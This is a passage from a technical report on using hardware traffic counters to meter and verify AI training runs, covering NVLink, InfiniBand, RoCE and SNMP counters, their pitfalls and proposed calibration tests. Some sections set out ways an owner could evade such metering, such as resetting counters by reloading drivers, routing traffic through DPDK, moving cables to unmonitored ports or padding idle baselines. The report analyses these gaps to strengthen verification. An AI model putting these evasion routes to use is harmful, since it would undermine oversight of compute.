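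The catalogue also gives no rule on whether another profiling tool can interrupt the collection of NVLink data. Performance tools often have to program a limited set of hardware counters, and two tools may need the same ones. If an engineer's profiler stopped DCGM's collection for an hour, a record of rates would lose that hour's traffic, but a running total that the hardware kept separately would still include it. DCGM also has a test command that accepts certain "injectable" fields, which bears on who can alter a reading.

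### Adding up rates

A reader can calculate a total from a series of rates by multiplying each rate by the time it covers and adding the results, if the length of each interval is known and the intervals follow one another without gaps. NVIDIA's lists of GPM metrics and DCGM fields give no averaging interval for the NVLink rates, so a reader can't assume that a value covers the whole time since the last reading.

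A job might make one update per second, with each GPU sending 448 MB over a single link in a 9-millisecond burst, or about 1,613 GB an hour. A program might measure this traffic by reading, once a second, a tool that reports the average rate over 100 milliseconds. If the burst falls inside the averaging window, the tool reports 4.48 GB per second. The program multiplies this by one second and adds 4.48 GB to its total, ten times the true amount. If the burst falls outside the window, the program adds nothing.

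These errors would roughly cancel over a long period if the readings were randomly timed, because about one window in ten would catch the burst. But training jobs and monitoring programs both repeat at regular intervals. If the two intervals are close, the readings can catch every burst for a long stretch, or miss every one. The hourly result could then be anywhere from zero to more than 16,000 GB. The difference between two readings of a running total, taken at the start and end of the hour, would be 1,613 GB in every case.

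Rates are still useful for recognising the pattern of a job. Recording both rates and totals is better than recording either alone, because if the sum of the rates differs from the increase in the total, the sampling missed something or the total restarted.

### Counters on NVSwitch chips

When GPUs communicate through an NVSwitch, the switch counts traffic at both its entry and exit ports. Data that passes through one switch is therefore counted four times along its route, as it is on the network.

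DCGM has transmit and receive "throughput counters" for individual switch ports and another pair of throughput fields for the whole switch. NVIDIA numbers the ports 0 to 17, which may be a leftover from an older chip, since the same document allows for 36 links on a single GPU. None of these entries has a unit, starting point or overflow rule. The switch also sorts latency measurements into low, medium, high and "panic" groups, which can help engineers find congestion but don't measure volume.

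Anyone who knows which GPU link goes to which switch port can cross-check the duplicate counts. For each port, DCGM can report the type of device at the other end, its PCIe address and its link number. NVML offers similar information from the GPU's side. A program can use this information to match the two ends of a link and compare their counts, but this offers little protection against an owner who controls the software at both ends.

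DCGM can also attach identifying details to a reading, such as the GPU's unique identifier, the serial number of its board, and the serial number and slot of the chassis that holds it. An inspector could use these details to find the physical GPU, but they are only text, like the network identifiers discussed earlier.

### PCIe bytes and the warning about wrapping

Measuring all of a GPU's traffic also requires the PCIe counts, which cover the gradients sent to other servers. NVML has fields for bytes sent and received over PCIe, and NVIDIA warns about these fields, "Value can be wrapped."

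The warning is useful, but the entry doesn't give the counter's width, which a program needs to correct for a wrap. A GPU that kept a 400-gigabit NIC busy would wrap a 32-bit counter of single bytes every 86 milliseconds, so a program that read it once a second would miss about 11 wraps between readings. A 64-bit counter would take almost 12 years to wrap with the same traffic.

GPM and DCGM also provide PCIe totals, described as "since reboot" and "cumulative" respectively. Neither description repeats the warning. The totals might come from a wider register, or from software that adds up the readings of a narrow one.

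Data can also leave some GPUs over a chip-to-chip (C2C) link. NVIDIA sells modules in which this link connects a GPU to an NVIDIA CPU. DCGM counts the bytes on the link both with and without headers. Data could travel over it to the CPU, and from there to a NIC, without appearing in the GPU's NVLink or PCIe counts, so a meter for such a module would have to include the C2C fields.

### Width, restarts and partitions

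The NVLink entries have no warning about wrapping. The registers may be wide enough not to need one, the driver may extend them in software, or NVIDIA may have left the warning out by oversight. NVML's old read function returns its values in a 64-bit variable, but the hardware register behind it could be narrower.

On a link that carries 50 GB per second in one direction, a counter of KiB would reach its limit after 88 seconds if it were 32 bits wide, and after roughly 12,000 years if it were 64 bits wide. A 64-bit sum in single bytes over 18 such links would reach its limit after 237 days of continuous traffic at full rate in one direction. Real jobs leave their links idle part of the time, so this would take longer in practice, but a meter meant to run for years would still need a rule for handling a sum that reaches its limit.

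It is equally unclear when the NVLink counts start. NVIDIA defines a GPU's total energy consumption as the amount used since the driver, the software that connects the GPU to the operating system, was last reloaded. It labels some memory error counts "persistent" and others "volatile", but gives the NVLink throughput and byte fields no such label. If these fields restart from zero when the driver reloads, an owner could clear them without a reset function by unloading the driver between jobs.

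NVIDIA doesn't define GPM's phrase "since reboot", which could refer to a restart of the whole server or to a reset of the GPU alone.

A verifier could use the other counters to look for restarts. A GPU that draws 700 watts adds about 60 megajoules a day to its energy total, so if the total is lower on Friday than on Monday, the driver has reloaded in between and the verifier should check the NVLink totals more closely. GPM also counts the cycles elapsed in the GPU's processing units "since reboot". If that count restarts together with the NVLink totals, as the shared wording suggests, it gives a rough age for them. The InfiniBand tables list nothing similar. Neither method recovers the missing traffic, and the energy check misses a restart if the total has climbed past its old value by the next reading, which is less likely when readings are frequent.

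NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature lets an operator divide one GPU into several isolated instances and assign them to different users. DCGM shows whether MIG is on, but the NVLink entries don't specify whether a program inside one instance gets the traffic of the whole GPU, only its own share, or no reading. If four instances each returned the total for the whole GPU, adding their readings would count the same traffic four times.

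## Ethernet adapter statistics and RDMA traffic

Many AI clusters send gradients between servers over Ethernet, using RoCE. An Ethernet NIC keeps separate traffic totals for several points between a program and the cable. The operating system's total for the interface is the easiest to find, but it can miss almost all of the gradient traffic.

### From the operating system to the cable

Linux keeps the same 25 statistics for every network interface, whichever company made the NIC. They include bytes and packets in each direction, and every field is 64 bits wide, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Interface statistics*. The command "ip -s link" prints the main ones.

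A second program, ethtool, gives more detail. Some of its statistics have standard definitions, and the NIC is supposed to maintain these itself. The driver's developers define the rest, which can mix counts made in software and hardware.

The Linux kernel documentation's *Ethtool counters* (2023) describes the counters kept by mlx5, the driver for NVIDIA's ConnectX adapters. When a program sends data over an ordinary protocol such as TCP, the kernel places the packets in a ring, a queue in the server's memory from which the adapter fetches them. The driver counts the bytes and packets on each ring and adds these counts to get totals for the interface.

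The packets then enter the NIC. One NIC can appear to the server as several devices, called a physical function and virtual functions, so that several virtual machines can share it. Each function has a virtual port (vPort) on a small switch inside the NIC, and the NIC counts the traffic through each vPort. The last counting point is the physical port, where the cable plugs in.

RDMA has its own counters in the sysfs directories described earlier for InfiniBand. NVIDIA's driver manual page *Ethernet Interface* gives the same location for RoCE.

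### One transfer, six readings

NVIDIA's *Monitor the RoCE Service* explains that RoCE moves data without using the server's CPUs. The kernel therefore never handles the packets and doesn't count them in its interface total.

The counter definitions in the mlx5 documentation imply that the ring counters leave out RDMA traffic, though the documentation doesn't say so outright. The ring counters come from the driver software, and a diagram shows the Ethernet driver and the RDMA driver as separate boxes above the same function. At the vPort, the ordinary byte counters explicitly exclude RDMA traffic, and another set of counters covers it. The physical-port counters have no such exclusion.

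Suppose that a GPU's 448 MB of gradients from the earlier example leaves through one NIC over RoCE. During the same second, the server also sends 2 MB of logs over TCP. Leaving aside packet headers and retransmissions, the sender's counters should rise as follows:

| Layer | Counter | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | interface total, tx_bytes | 2 MB |
| Driver software | ethtool, tx_bytes | 2 MB |
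| Virtual port, without RDMA | tx_vport_unicast_bytes | 2 MB |
| Virtual port, RDMA only | tx_vport_rdma_unicast_bytes | 448 MB |
| RDMA files in sysfs | port_xmit_data | 112 million units of four octets |
| Physical port | tx_bytes_phy | 450 MB |

The operating system reports 0.4 per cent of the traffic that crossed the cable. Even without tampering, a monitoring page that used its totals would show a cluster as nearly idle during a training run.

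These values apply to mlx5. Another company's driver might take the interface total from a hardware register that includes RoCE, so an inspector should send a known RoCE transfer through each type of NIC and check which totals increase.

The mlx5 documentation labels traffic counters "informative" or "acceleration" and warns that acceleration counters count the same traffic a second time. This is true of the bytes that the NIC splits into packets for the kernel, which the ring total already includes. It is not true of the vPort's RDMA counters, which are also labeled "acceleration", because the informative counters beside them exclude RDMA. Excluding every acceleration counter to avoid double counting would therefore miss RDMA traffic, including gradients.

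The ethtool command prints the vPort's RDMA bytes, although NVIDIA describes RoCE counters as available "only through sysfs" and its *InfiniBand Interface* (2026) repeats this for RDMA counters in general. The restriction presumably applies to the particular counters in the sysfs directories, many of which ethtool doesn't show.

### Other traffic outside the kernel's totals

Programs can also bypass the kernel without RoCE by using DPDK, a toolkit that lets them exchange ordinary Ethernet packets directly with the NIC. On mlx5, the vPort counters that exclude RDMA traffic include DPDK traffic. If an owner moved gradients with DPDK instead of RoCE, the interface total and the RDMA counters would both stay low, but the physical-port total would still rise.

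XDP, a Linux feature that runs small programs on packets as they reach the driver, has a similar effect. When an XDP program sends a packet straight back out or redirects it to another interface, the vPort and physical-port counters include the packet but the usual software counters do not.

The physical port counters therefore cover the most traffic, but they miss data that never reaches the cable. For example, two virtual machines on one server can exchange packets through the switch inside their shared NIC. mlx5 has separate vPort counters for these looped-back packets and bytes. A meter would need them wherever an owner could split one job across several virtual machines.

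A virtual machine can't read the physical-port counters, so a cloud customer sees only its own vPorts and software totals. The cloud operator can read the physical port, and NVIDIA's driver lets the physical function read the counters of the virtual functions. A verifier who relied on customers' reports would have no total for the cable.

Some NICs connect several servers to one network port. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the standard ethtool statistics on such hardware may count the whole port's traffic rather than each server's. If four servers share a port that sends 450 MB and each reports the port's total, a verifier who adds the reports gets 1,800 MB. To prevent this overcounting, the inventory has to record which servers share which port.

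The physical port counters combine gradient traffic with everything else on the cable, but the mlx5 driver can also count bytes separately for each of eight priority levels. If the operator gives RoCE its own level, that level's count separates RoCE traffic from logs and storage. This depends on the operator's configuration, as does the split by InfiniBand service level.

### Four bytes per packet

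Counters at different layers also include different bytes. Every Ethernet packet ends with a four-byte checksum, the frame check sequence. Linux's interface totals are meant to exclude it, while mlx5's count of bytes received at the physical port includes it along with the Ethernet header. The documentation doesn't specify whether the count of bytes transmitted at the physical port includes the checksum or the header, but it probably includes both.

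The four-byte checksum adds little to the byte count of bulk transfers. If each packet carries 4,096 bytes of data, 448 MB takes 109,375 packets, and their checksums add up to 437,500 bytes, or 0.1 per cent. On a stream of 64-byte packets, checksums would make up more than 6 per cent of the physical-port total. A verifier comparing byte counts from two layers can correct for the difference by subtracting four bytes per packet from the physical-port total.

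The two totals also differ in timing. Linux counts a packet as sent once the NIC has copied it out of the server's memory, even if it never leaves the NIC. mlx5 separately counts packets that the port discarded during transmission, for instance because the link was down. On a healthy link, the two totals should differ only by the few packets still inside the NIC.

### Octet counters and 64-bit totals

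Switches and other network equipment usually report their totals through the Simple Network Management Protocol (SNMP). A program can request the values defined in a management information base (MIB). McCloghrie and Kastenholz define the MIB for interfaces, which includes ifInOctets and ifOutOctets, the total octets received and sent. Both totals include "framing characters", so they cover more than the payload. The 64-bit versions are ifHCInOctets and ifHCOutOctets (HC stands for high capacity).

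The required width depends on the speed of the interface:

- Up to 20 megabits per second, 32-bit counters are enough for both octets and packets.
- Above 20 and below 650 megabits per second, octets need 64 bits and packets need 32.
- From 650 megabits per second, both need 64 bits.

The limits spare slower interfaces the wide counters, which the authors considered costly and expected to have patchy support at first. A 400-gigabit port is more than 600 times as fast as the highest threshold, so any switch that follows the specification has to offer 64-bit totals for it. On a full link, each counter would last this long:

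| Counter at 400 gigabits per second | 32 bits | 64 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Octets | 0.09 seconds | about 12 years |
| Packets of about 4,100 octets | 6 minutes | about 48,000 years |
| Packets of 64 octets | 7 seconds | about 980 years |

The last row allows for the 20 bytes of marker and gap that Ethernet adds between packets. At 800 gigabits per second, all of these times halve.

A monitoring program can still undercount traffic by reading the old 32-bit counters, because the specification requires a device to keep offering them beside the new ones. In the training example, ifOutOctets would wrap during the tenth update. A program that read it every five minutes on a full link could miss nearly 3,500 wraps between readings, and would report less than 4.3 GB when the port had sent 15,000 GB. The error would not be apparent from that reading alone, but it would be obvious from the interface's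 speed and the 64-bit total.

One cable can also have several rows in the table of interfaces, because the specification gives each protocol layer below the internet protocol its own row. Adding up every row would count some traffic twice. A companion table shows how the rows are layered, but it is optional, so for some equipment the verifier would have to work out the layers from the configuration.

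A row's number can change when the device restarts, so a verifier who identified ports by row number alone might subtract one port's Monday total from another port's Tuesday total. The interface's name and hardware address are safer identifiers. Each interface also has a free-text label that survives restarts, but whoever manages the network writes it.

Even within a row, the packet total for sent traffic includes packets that higher layers asked the interface to send but that it discarded, while the octet total covers only what the interface transmitted. Dividing octets by packets on a congested port would therefore underestimate the average packet size.

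### The discontinuity timestamp

The ifCounterDiscontinuityTime field, which a meter requires, records the time of the last break in an interface's counts. It is mandatory for every interface that has to keep counters.

The timestamp field lets an interface that comes back without its old totals keep its row number. Before the field existed, such an interface had to take a new number so that no program would subtract the old totals from the new ones. McCloghrie and Kastenholz mention a survey in which many devices and monitoring programs did not follow that rule correctly.

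The timestamp comes from sysUpTime, a clock that starts at zero whenever the device's management software starts. Suppose a verifier reads a port when the clock is at 1,000 hours and the timestamp is zero, which means the counters have not been interrupted since the start. A day later, the clock is at 1,024 hours and the timestamp is 1,010. The counters were interrupted ten hours after the first reading, so the verifier has to discard the difference between the two totals.

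The specification calls for monitoring programs to check both the timestamp and the clock every time, because the timestamp alone may not reveal a restart. If the management software restarts between the readings, the timestamp returns to zero and may look unchanged, but the clock shows a few hours instead of 1,024 hours.

This is the best feature of the standard Ethernet statistics for a meter, and nothing in the InfiniBand or NVLink totals matches it. But it records only the latest break, so five resets in one night look the same as one. It also covers all of an interface's counters together and doesn't show which of them changed.

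None of the 25 values in Linux's own interface statistics is a time, so a program that reads them directly on a server has to detect breaks in the count itself, for example by checking whether a total has fallen. This check misses a total that restarts and climbs past its old value before the next reading. A 400-gigabit link at full rate can bring a total from zero back to 900 GB in 18 seconds.

### Restarts and clear commands

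Users cannot reset a traffic total by writing zero to it through SNMP or sysfs. The interfaces MIB makes its counters read-only, and the Linux kernel documentation's *sysfs class infiniband* marks RDMA port counters as read-only too. To lower a total, an owner has to restart whatever stores it or find a separate clear command.

Reloading the mlx5 driver should reset the ring and interface totals, because the driver keeps them in software. The physical-port totals come from the NIC and could survive the reload. If they do, the software totals will drop while the physical-port totals keep rising, which shows that a reload occurred. A firmware reset or power loss is more likely to clear the NIC's own counts, and the driver usually has to restart as well, so both sets of totals would drop.

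Taking an interface down and up again is a milder step. The driver may keep the totals or reset them, and this could differ between drivers. All of this is inferred from where the counts are stored. An inspector could settle it in a few minutes per adapter model by reading the counters at every layer, performing each kind of restart and reading them again.

A clear command on a switch can either set the hardware counter to zero or have the switch's software store the current value and subtract it from what it displays later. With the second method, the console shows zero while a program that reads the underlying counter still gets the full total. A verifier should clear a test port once and compare the console with SNMP, including the discontinuity timestamp.

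mlx5 has a few counters that could help to date a restart or expose interference. One, rx_bits_phy, gives the amount of traffic that the port could have received. At a constant 400 gigabits per second, it should grow by about 34.6 quadrillion bits a day, so dividing it by the link rate gives a rough age for the count. If it restarts together with the byte totals, that is their age too. Other counters record how often the link went down and how often someone removed the plug-in module that holds the cable's transceiver. A module removed twice during a quiet week would be worth a question, since the owner might have moved the cable to an unmonitored port.

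The switch at the other end of the cable offers a more direct check. It counts the same packets as they arrive, including RoCE packets, and restarting the server does not reset its totals. NVIDIA's monitoring tool netq can show a switch's RoCE counters separately from its general ones, including around a chosen time in the past.

### Samples every 100 microseconds

Recent NVIDIA adapters can also sample counters on their own. NVIDIA's *DOCA Telemetry Diag* describes a programming library for ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and BlueField-3 devices. The device records chosen counters, including bytes received and sent at the physical port, with timestamps in a circular buffer in its firmware.

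In NVIDIA's example, the device takes a sample every 100 microseconds, a thousand times as often as the NVLink sampling on Rubin GPUs. A 400-gigabit link at full speed carries 5 MB in that time, so the 448 MB of gradients would spread over about 90 samples, rather than one or two with NVLink. A verifier could see when each burst began and ended, and how far below full speed the link ran during it.

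A program that collects the samples every 500 milliseconds gets 5,000 each time. NVIDIA recommends a buffer at least twice that size, because new samples overwrite the oldest ones when the buffer is full. A 10,000-sample buffer covers one second. If the program waits longer than that between collections, it loses detail about timing but not the total number of bytes, since the byte counters normally only rise.

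That changes if the user turns on an option that clears the counters at the start of every sampling period. Each sample then covers only its own interval, so the bytes counted in an overwritten sample are lost. The option works only in a mode that starts all measurements in the same clock cycle, and in that mode the counters stop while the device collects each sample. If collection took 5 microseconds after every 100 of counting, the samples would miss almost 5 per cent of a steady stream. A test on one device would show whether clearing the counters also lowers the totals that ethtool reports for the same port.

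In "single domain" mode, one of the library's two modes, only one program at a time controls the sampling. A second program can take over by force, which is meant for cases where the first has crashed. A verifier's recorder could lose its data stream this way, so it should log every interruption.

### Comparing one vendor with another

Interface totals have the same names across all Linux drivers, but the definitions of some error statistics reported with them vary by driver. For example, the Linux kernel documentation's *sysfs-class-net-statistics* refers readers to the individual driver for the exact definition of packets aborted during transmission. Linux's standard ethtool groups are safer to use because their names and definitions follow published Ethernet standards. Driver-defined statistics can differ in name, scope and the events they include.

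AMD's *List of Available AINIC Metrics* covers that company's network adapters for AI clusters. It refers to packets as frames. Set beside the physical-port counters of mlx5, its counts of sent frames show how much work a mapping takes:

| Quantity sent | mlx5 | AMD | Mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| All packets | tx_packets_phy | FRAMES_TX_ALL | check whether both include bad and pause packets |
| Packets to one destination | no physical-port counter | FRAMES_TX_UNICAST | on mlx5, subtract multicast and broadcast from the total |
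| Packets to several destinations | tx_multicast_phy | FRAMES_TX_MULTICAST | direct, by description |
| Requests to pause one priority level | one counter per level | FRAMES_TX_PRIPAUSE | add up the eight mlx5 counters |
| Truncated packets | no direct match | FRAMES_TX_TRUNCATED | none |

Even the first row needs a test, because the vendors may treat bad frames differently. AMD counts "all frames transmitted by the device" and also counts bad frames separately, which suggests that the total includes them. NVIDIA describes its counter only as packets transmitted on the physical port. The mlx5 counters for priority pauses exist only for priority levels where the operator has enabled pauses, so a missing value may mean that the feature is off.

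Byte totals also need a mapping before anyone adds them up across a mixed cluster. For each NIC model, the mapping has to record the counter's layer, whether it includes RDMA traffic, whether it includes headers and the checksum, and its unit. Even on a single mlx5 adapter, the RDMA files in sysfs and the physical-port counter differ in three of these four respects.

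## Controlled tests of counters against known traffic

The manuals describe what a counter should record. Testing this requires sending a known amount of data and comparing it with the increase in the count. Researchers have published few such tests for the counters a traffic meter would use, and the most precise test covers a related quantity, the traffic between a GPU and its memory.

### One gigabyte over eight GPUs

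A ring all-reduce, in which GPUs sum their data by passing chunks around a ring, is a convenient test load because the formula given earlier gives its traffic volume. If eight GPUs each hold 1 GB, each sends 14 chunks of 125 MB, or 1.75 GB.

This figure, which Avesani and colleagues treat as a baseline, counts only the payload. The traffic on the wire is larger, so a port total of 1.78 GB may be exactly right for a counter that includes headers.

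For RoCE v2, the version of RoCE that routers can forward, *A 40 Gbit/s FPGA-based RoCEv2 transport for detector readout* (2026) assumes 82 bytes of overhead per packet. The standard headers and checksums account for 62 of them. The other 20 are the marker and gap between packets, which take up time on the cable but don't enter an octet count. For InfiniBand, *On the Impact of Intra-node Communication* (2025) puts the headers at 60 bytes of a 4,096-byte packet, which leaves 4,036 bytes for data. If all of one GPU's 1.75 GB leaves through a single type of link, its transmit count should rise as follows:

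| Counter and unit | Packet size | Payload alone | With headers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink, KiB | not public | 1,708,984 | not public |
| InfiniBand, units of four octets | 4,096 bytes in all | 437.5 million | about 444 million |
| Ethernet, octets | 4,096 bytes of data | 1,750 million | 1,776 million |
| Ethernet, octets | 1,024 bytes of data | 1,750 million | 1,856 million |

The row that applies depends on how the GPUs are divided among servers. If all eight share a server, the network counters barely increase. If each has its own server, all the traffic crosses the network. With four GPUs in each of two servers, the ring passes between the servers twice, so two GPUs each send their 1.75 GB over the network and the other six send theirs over NVLink.

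### Known copies on the GB10

Panigrahy, Kota and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring GPU Memory Traffic on the NVIDIA GB10 Without C2C Telemetry*, tested counters on a desktop AI chip that joins a CPU and a Blackwell GPU through a C2C link. The GPU has no memory of its own, so it fetches data over this link unless its L2 cache, a small store on the GPU, already holds a copy. On the systems they tested, NVML listed the C2C links but did not report their traffic, and DCGM's profiling failed to load, so they used five L2 cache counters, which count data in 32-byte sectors.

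Their test program copied 2 GiB into and out of GPU memory, and made the GPU write and read 4 GiB. A separate process sampled the counters every 10 ms through CUPTI, NVIDIA's programming interface for profiling tools. On a DGX Spark without a desktop display, the counts matched the known volumes within 0.005 per cent. On an Acer GN100, the largest error was 0.28 per cent, in the read test. The Acer's desktop also read memory in bursts to update the screen, and the researchers could subtract these reads only approximately.

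Other checks in the same study show that a precise counter can still give a misleading total. A program that copied 2 GiB produced a count of 2.0141 to 2.0158 GiB, because starting NVIDIA's CUDA software moved another 15 MiB. Copying 4 GiB from one GPU buffer to another produced 8.8 GiB of memory traffic, because the GPU read and wrote every byte and the program also cleared its buffers. Repeated reads of a 16 MiB buffer added almost no memory traffic, because the data was already in the cache.

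The largest discrepancy came from writes to pageable memory, ordinary memory that the operating system may move. These writes produced 15.2 per cent more write sectors than expected on both machines, and the researchers could not tell whether the excess was real traffic or a counting effect. A test therefore has to include the kinds of transfer that a real job uses, because good agreement on one kind is weak evidence of agreement on another.

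Panigrahy and colleagues also rejected a counter that looked suitable at first because it rose during copies. It counted address translations, and each translation corresponded to 2,055 bytes with one type of buffer and 3,690 with another. An inspector who calibrated the counter on the first type would have underestimated traffic from the second by 44 per cent.

This is good evidence that software can read GPU counters accurately while a program runs. But the study measured traffic at the cache rather than on the link, used only two machines with the same driver version, and did not involve NVLink between separate GPUs.

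### NVLink between GPUs

No published test seems to compare the NVLink totals in NVML or DCGM with a known payload. The nearest is a set of experiments in *NVBleed* (2025), a security paper that used the NVLink counters available through CUPTI. When blocks of different sizes were copied from one GPU to another, the receiving GPU's receive counts were much higher than its transmit counts, as one would expect.

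They also ran one program that measured its own transfers while other traffic shared the link. The "user" counters covered only the program's own data, while the "total" counters also included the other traffic, which a meter would need to count. These experiments show which direction and whose traffic each counter covers, but an accuracy test would also need the percentage difference between the bytes sent and the bytes counted.

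Engineers have had trouble getting any reading from some profiling tools. In *Fail to find metric & No metrics to collect found in sections*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user tried to measure the bytes crossing NVLink on V100 GPUs. The tool failed to find the metric until the user added ".sum" to its name, and the tool's built-in NVLink table stayed empty.

An accuracy test also needs an independent figure for the data sent. Several tools can supply one for NCCL, NVIDIA's library for exchanges such as all-reduce. *Monitoring Collective Communication Among GPUs* (2021) extended an earlier tool, ComScribe, to record the volume of these exchanges. *Snoopie* (Issa, Sasongko and colleagues, 2024) also records the individual instructions with which one GPU reads or writes another's memory. It slows programs by a factor of 2 to 96, which rules it out for routine metering but matters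 little in a test of total volume. Its optional sampling would have to be off for the reference count to be complete.

*MCCL* (Ferrero, 2026) adds a running count of transmitted bytes to NCCL's GPU code. A tester could compare this count directly with the NVLink payload total.

### InfiniBand and Ethernet

The evidence for network counters is also indirect. The detector project compared its payload rate on a 40-gigabit link with the rate predicted from 82 bytes of overhead per packet. With 1,024 bytes of data per packet, it measured 36.895 gigabits per second against a predicted 37.034. With 4,096 bytes, it measured 39.171 against 39.215. Both results are within 0.4 per cent of the prediction, though the researchers were still investigating the gap at the smaller size. The test supports the overhead used in the table above, but it measured the payload rate, so a port counter on the same link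 could still be wrong.

*A Benchmark to Evaluate InfiniBand Solutions for Java Applications* (2019) reported InfiniBand overhead as a percentage of known payloads ranging from 1 byte to 1 MB. The tests used 56 gigabit-per-second ConnectX-3 adapters, which are several generations behind current hardware.

The monitoring system OSU INAM collects both numbers needed to test the accuracy of port counters. It records the bytes that each process sends and receives through MPI, a standard for communication between programs on supercomputers, according to *Cross-layer Visualization and Profiling of Network and I/O Communication for HPC Clusters* (2021). *ucTrace* (2026) describes how INAM correlates MPI data with measurements from the InfiniBand network. A controlled transfer on a cluster that uses INAM, with nothing else running, could measure the port counters' error with little extra work.

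Avesani and colleagues used tcpdump, a packet-capture program, to record real training traffic on seven servers joined by 10-gigabit links. They trained a GPT-2 model and reported all-reduce times of 170 ms on two GPUs and 340 ms on seven. If the gradients came to 256 MB, as in the paper's standard example, each of two GPUs would have to send 256 MB, which would take 205 ms at the full speed of the link, longer than the reported 170 ms. Part of the exchange may have overlapped with computation, or the gradients may have been smaller than in the example. A byte count from each port would have shown how much data was sent, which can't be confirmed from the duration alone.

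An independent copy of the packets provides a stricter check than software at either end of the link. *Understanding the Micro-Behaviors of Hardware Offloaded Network Stacks with Lumina* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that tests whether adapters handle network protocols correctly in hardware by sending a copy of every packet to separate servers for analysis. The same setup could test byte counters, because the copies show how many packets crossed the link and the size of each.

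### Why a correct count differs from the payload

*Packet size.* Sending the same 1.75 GB takes about 427,000 packets with 4,096 bytes of data each, or 1.71 million with 1,024 bytes each. If the counter includes 62 bytes of overhead per packet, the overhead adds 1.5 per cent to the count in the first case and 6.1 per cent in the second. With 128 bytes of data per packet, it would add 48 per cent. A verifier who knows both the packet and byte counts can remove most of this effect by subtracting the overhead of each packet.

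*Retransmission.* If the sender repeats 1 per cent of the larger packets, its port counts about 18 MB more, while the payload stays at 1.75 GB. The receiving port doesn't count packets that a switch dropped on the way, so the two ports' counts differ by the amount lost. *OptiNIC* (2025), which proposes an adapter that doesn't resend lost data, reports an average loss of less than 1 per cent of the data on its test network. The extra traffic can be larger than the loss, because some adapters respond to one missing packet by resending everything after it.

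*Background traffic.* Panigrahy and colleagues measured the idle rate just before each test and subtracted it:

net bytes = bytes during the test − idle rate × length of the test

If a port carries 20 MB per second of monitoring data and logs, this adds 40 MB to a two-second test, or 2.3 per cent of 1.75 GB. Subtracting the idle measurement removes this excess if the rate stays constant. The method suits a laboratory better than an inspection, because an owner could create extra traffic during the idle measurement and make the verifier subtract too much.

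*Sampling delay.* Reading a cumulative total early or late can assign bytes to the wrong period. A link carrying 50 GB per second moves 500 MB in 10 ms, so a reading taken 10 ms too early could miss more than a quarter of the 1.75 GB from one all-reduce. When a sample straddled the boundary between two phases, Panigrahy and colleagues divided its bytes in proportion to time, and they reported what fraction of the result depended on this assumption. A tester can avoid the problem by waiting until the link is quiet before taking the final reading. Where that isn't possible, the tester can reduce the relative error by repeating the operation, since 500 MB is only 0.03 per cent of the traffic from 1,000 all-reduces.

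### A test to fill the gaps

For NVLink, a tester would need one server with eight GPUs and no other jobs. The tester would first copy data of known size from one GPU to another, because a copy leaves no doubt about the route or the algorithm. The tester would then fix NCCL to the ring method and run the 1 GB all-reduce 1,000 times. Each GPU should send 1,750 GB, so NVML's payload total, summed over all links, should rise by 1,708,984,375 KiB. NCCL also exchanges small control messages, which may add slightly to the count. Ferrero's internal count would show whether NCCL sent the expected amount.

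The same run could be used to calibrate NVLink's protocol overhead, the NVLink 5 byte totals and the size of a flit, as suggested earlier. Reading DCGM at the same time would show whether its fields are totals or rates. Repeating the readings every few milliseconds after the transfer ends could also show how long the counters take to finish updating.

Testing the InfiniBand and RoCE counters would require only two servers and a switch. A program would send 1,750 GB by RDMA twice, first in 4,096-byte packets and then in 1,024-byte packets, while the tester recorded the adapter and switch counters on both sides. If the two runs gave different byte totals after the header correction, the assumed overhead or the counter would be wrong. The tester would then make the switch discard one packet in a thousand to find out which counters include retransmitted packets. No such results seem to have been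 published for the wide InfiniBand totals or for mlx5's separate RDMA and physical-port counts on current adapters.

Even a small test should read every port. *The Big Send-off* (2025) used packet counters on the Frontier supercomputer, where each server has four NICs, during exchanges of 256 and 512 MB. One communication library sent all its writes through one NIC and all its reads through another, while a second library spread both evenly across the four. With the first library, a tester who watched a single NIC and multiplied by four could have reported four times the true number of writes, or none, depending on the NIC.

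### Traffic predicted from a training configuration

A verifier doesn't know the payload of a real training run and would have to predict it from the owner's description of the model and its distribution across GPUs. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares predicted and measured traffic for three GPT-style models with 39 to 145 billion parameters on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs, and describes the volumes as closely aligned. Its accuracy figure of about 95 per cent is for predicted times and ratios, so it can't be used as an error rate for a byte counter.

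The calculation for their 39-billion-parameter model shows how much a verifier would have to know. In one configuration, 32 GPUs held two copies of the model. Each copy had four groups of layers, and within each group, four GPUs shared the work of every layer, an arrangement called tensor parallelism. For every sequence of 2,048 tokens, the four GPUs carried out six all-reduces per layer, each over 33.6 MB. With 12 layers in a group, each GPU sent

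12 × 6 × 33.6 MB × 2 × 3/4 = 3.6 GB per sequence

The gradient exchange between the two copies added 4.9 GB per GPU at each update, regardless of how many sequences the update covered. With hundreds of sequences per update, Li and colleagues found that tensor parallelism produced more than 99 per cent of the traffic volume. Operators usually keep tensor-parallel groups inside one server, so an NVLink total may track the number of tokens processed much more closely than a network total does.

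Two of the six all-reduces exist only because the GPUs recalculate some intermediate results to save memory. If the owner turned this off, the tensor-parallel traffic would fall by a third, even though the model and the training data stayed the same. ZeRO-3, another way to save memory, distributes the model's parameters among the GPUs and collects them when needed. Avesani and colleagues put its traffic at about 1.5 times that of ordinary gradient exchange, which would raise the 1.75 GB in the example to about 2.6 GB.

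Predictions are less reliable for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only some parts of the network. The route depends on the text, so the amount of data sent between any two GPUs varies during training. For one such model, Li and colleagues reported errors of 8 to 10 per cent, again in predicted times and ratios.

The split between NVLink and network traffic also varies widely. *NIXT* (2026) presents a tool for exporting NCCL's own records and applies it to a 340-billion-parameter model on 2,048 GPUs. Routes that used only NICs carried 70.4 per cent of the bytes, and routes that used only NVLink carried 29.6 per cent, although this job too used tensor parallelism. Fewer sequences per update could explain part of the difference from Li and colleagues' results, and some traffic may have bypassed NCCL. Either way, a verifier can't use a standard ratio to infer the traffic on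 one type of link from measurements of the other.

### What an accurate count leaves open

Even a perfect byte count would not directly give the size of a training run, because compression changes the volume of traffic. An owner who sends gradients as 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers halves the count for the same update.

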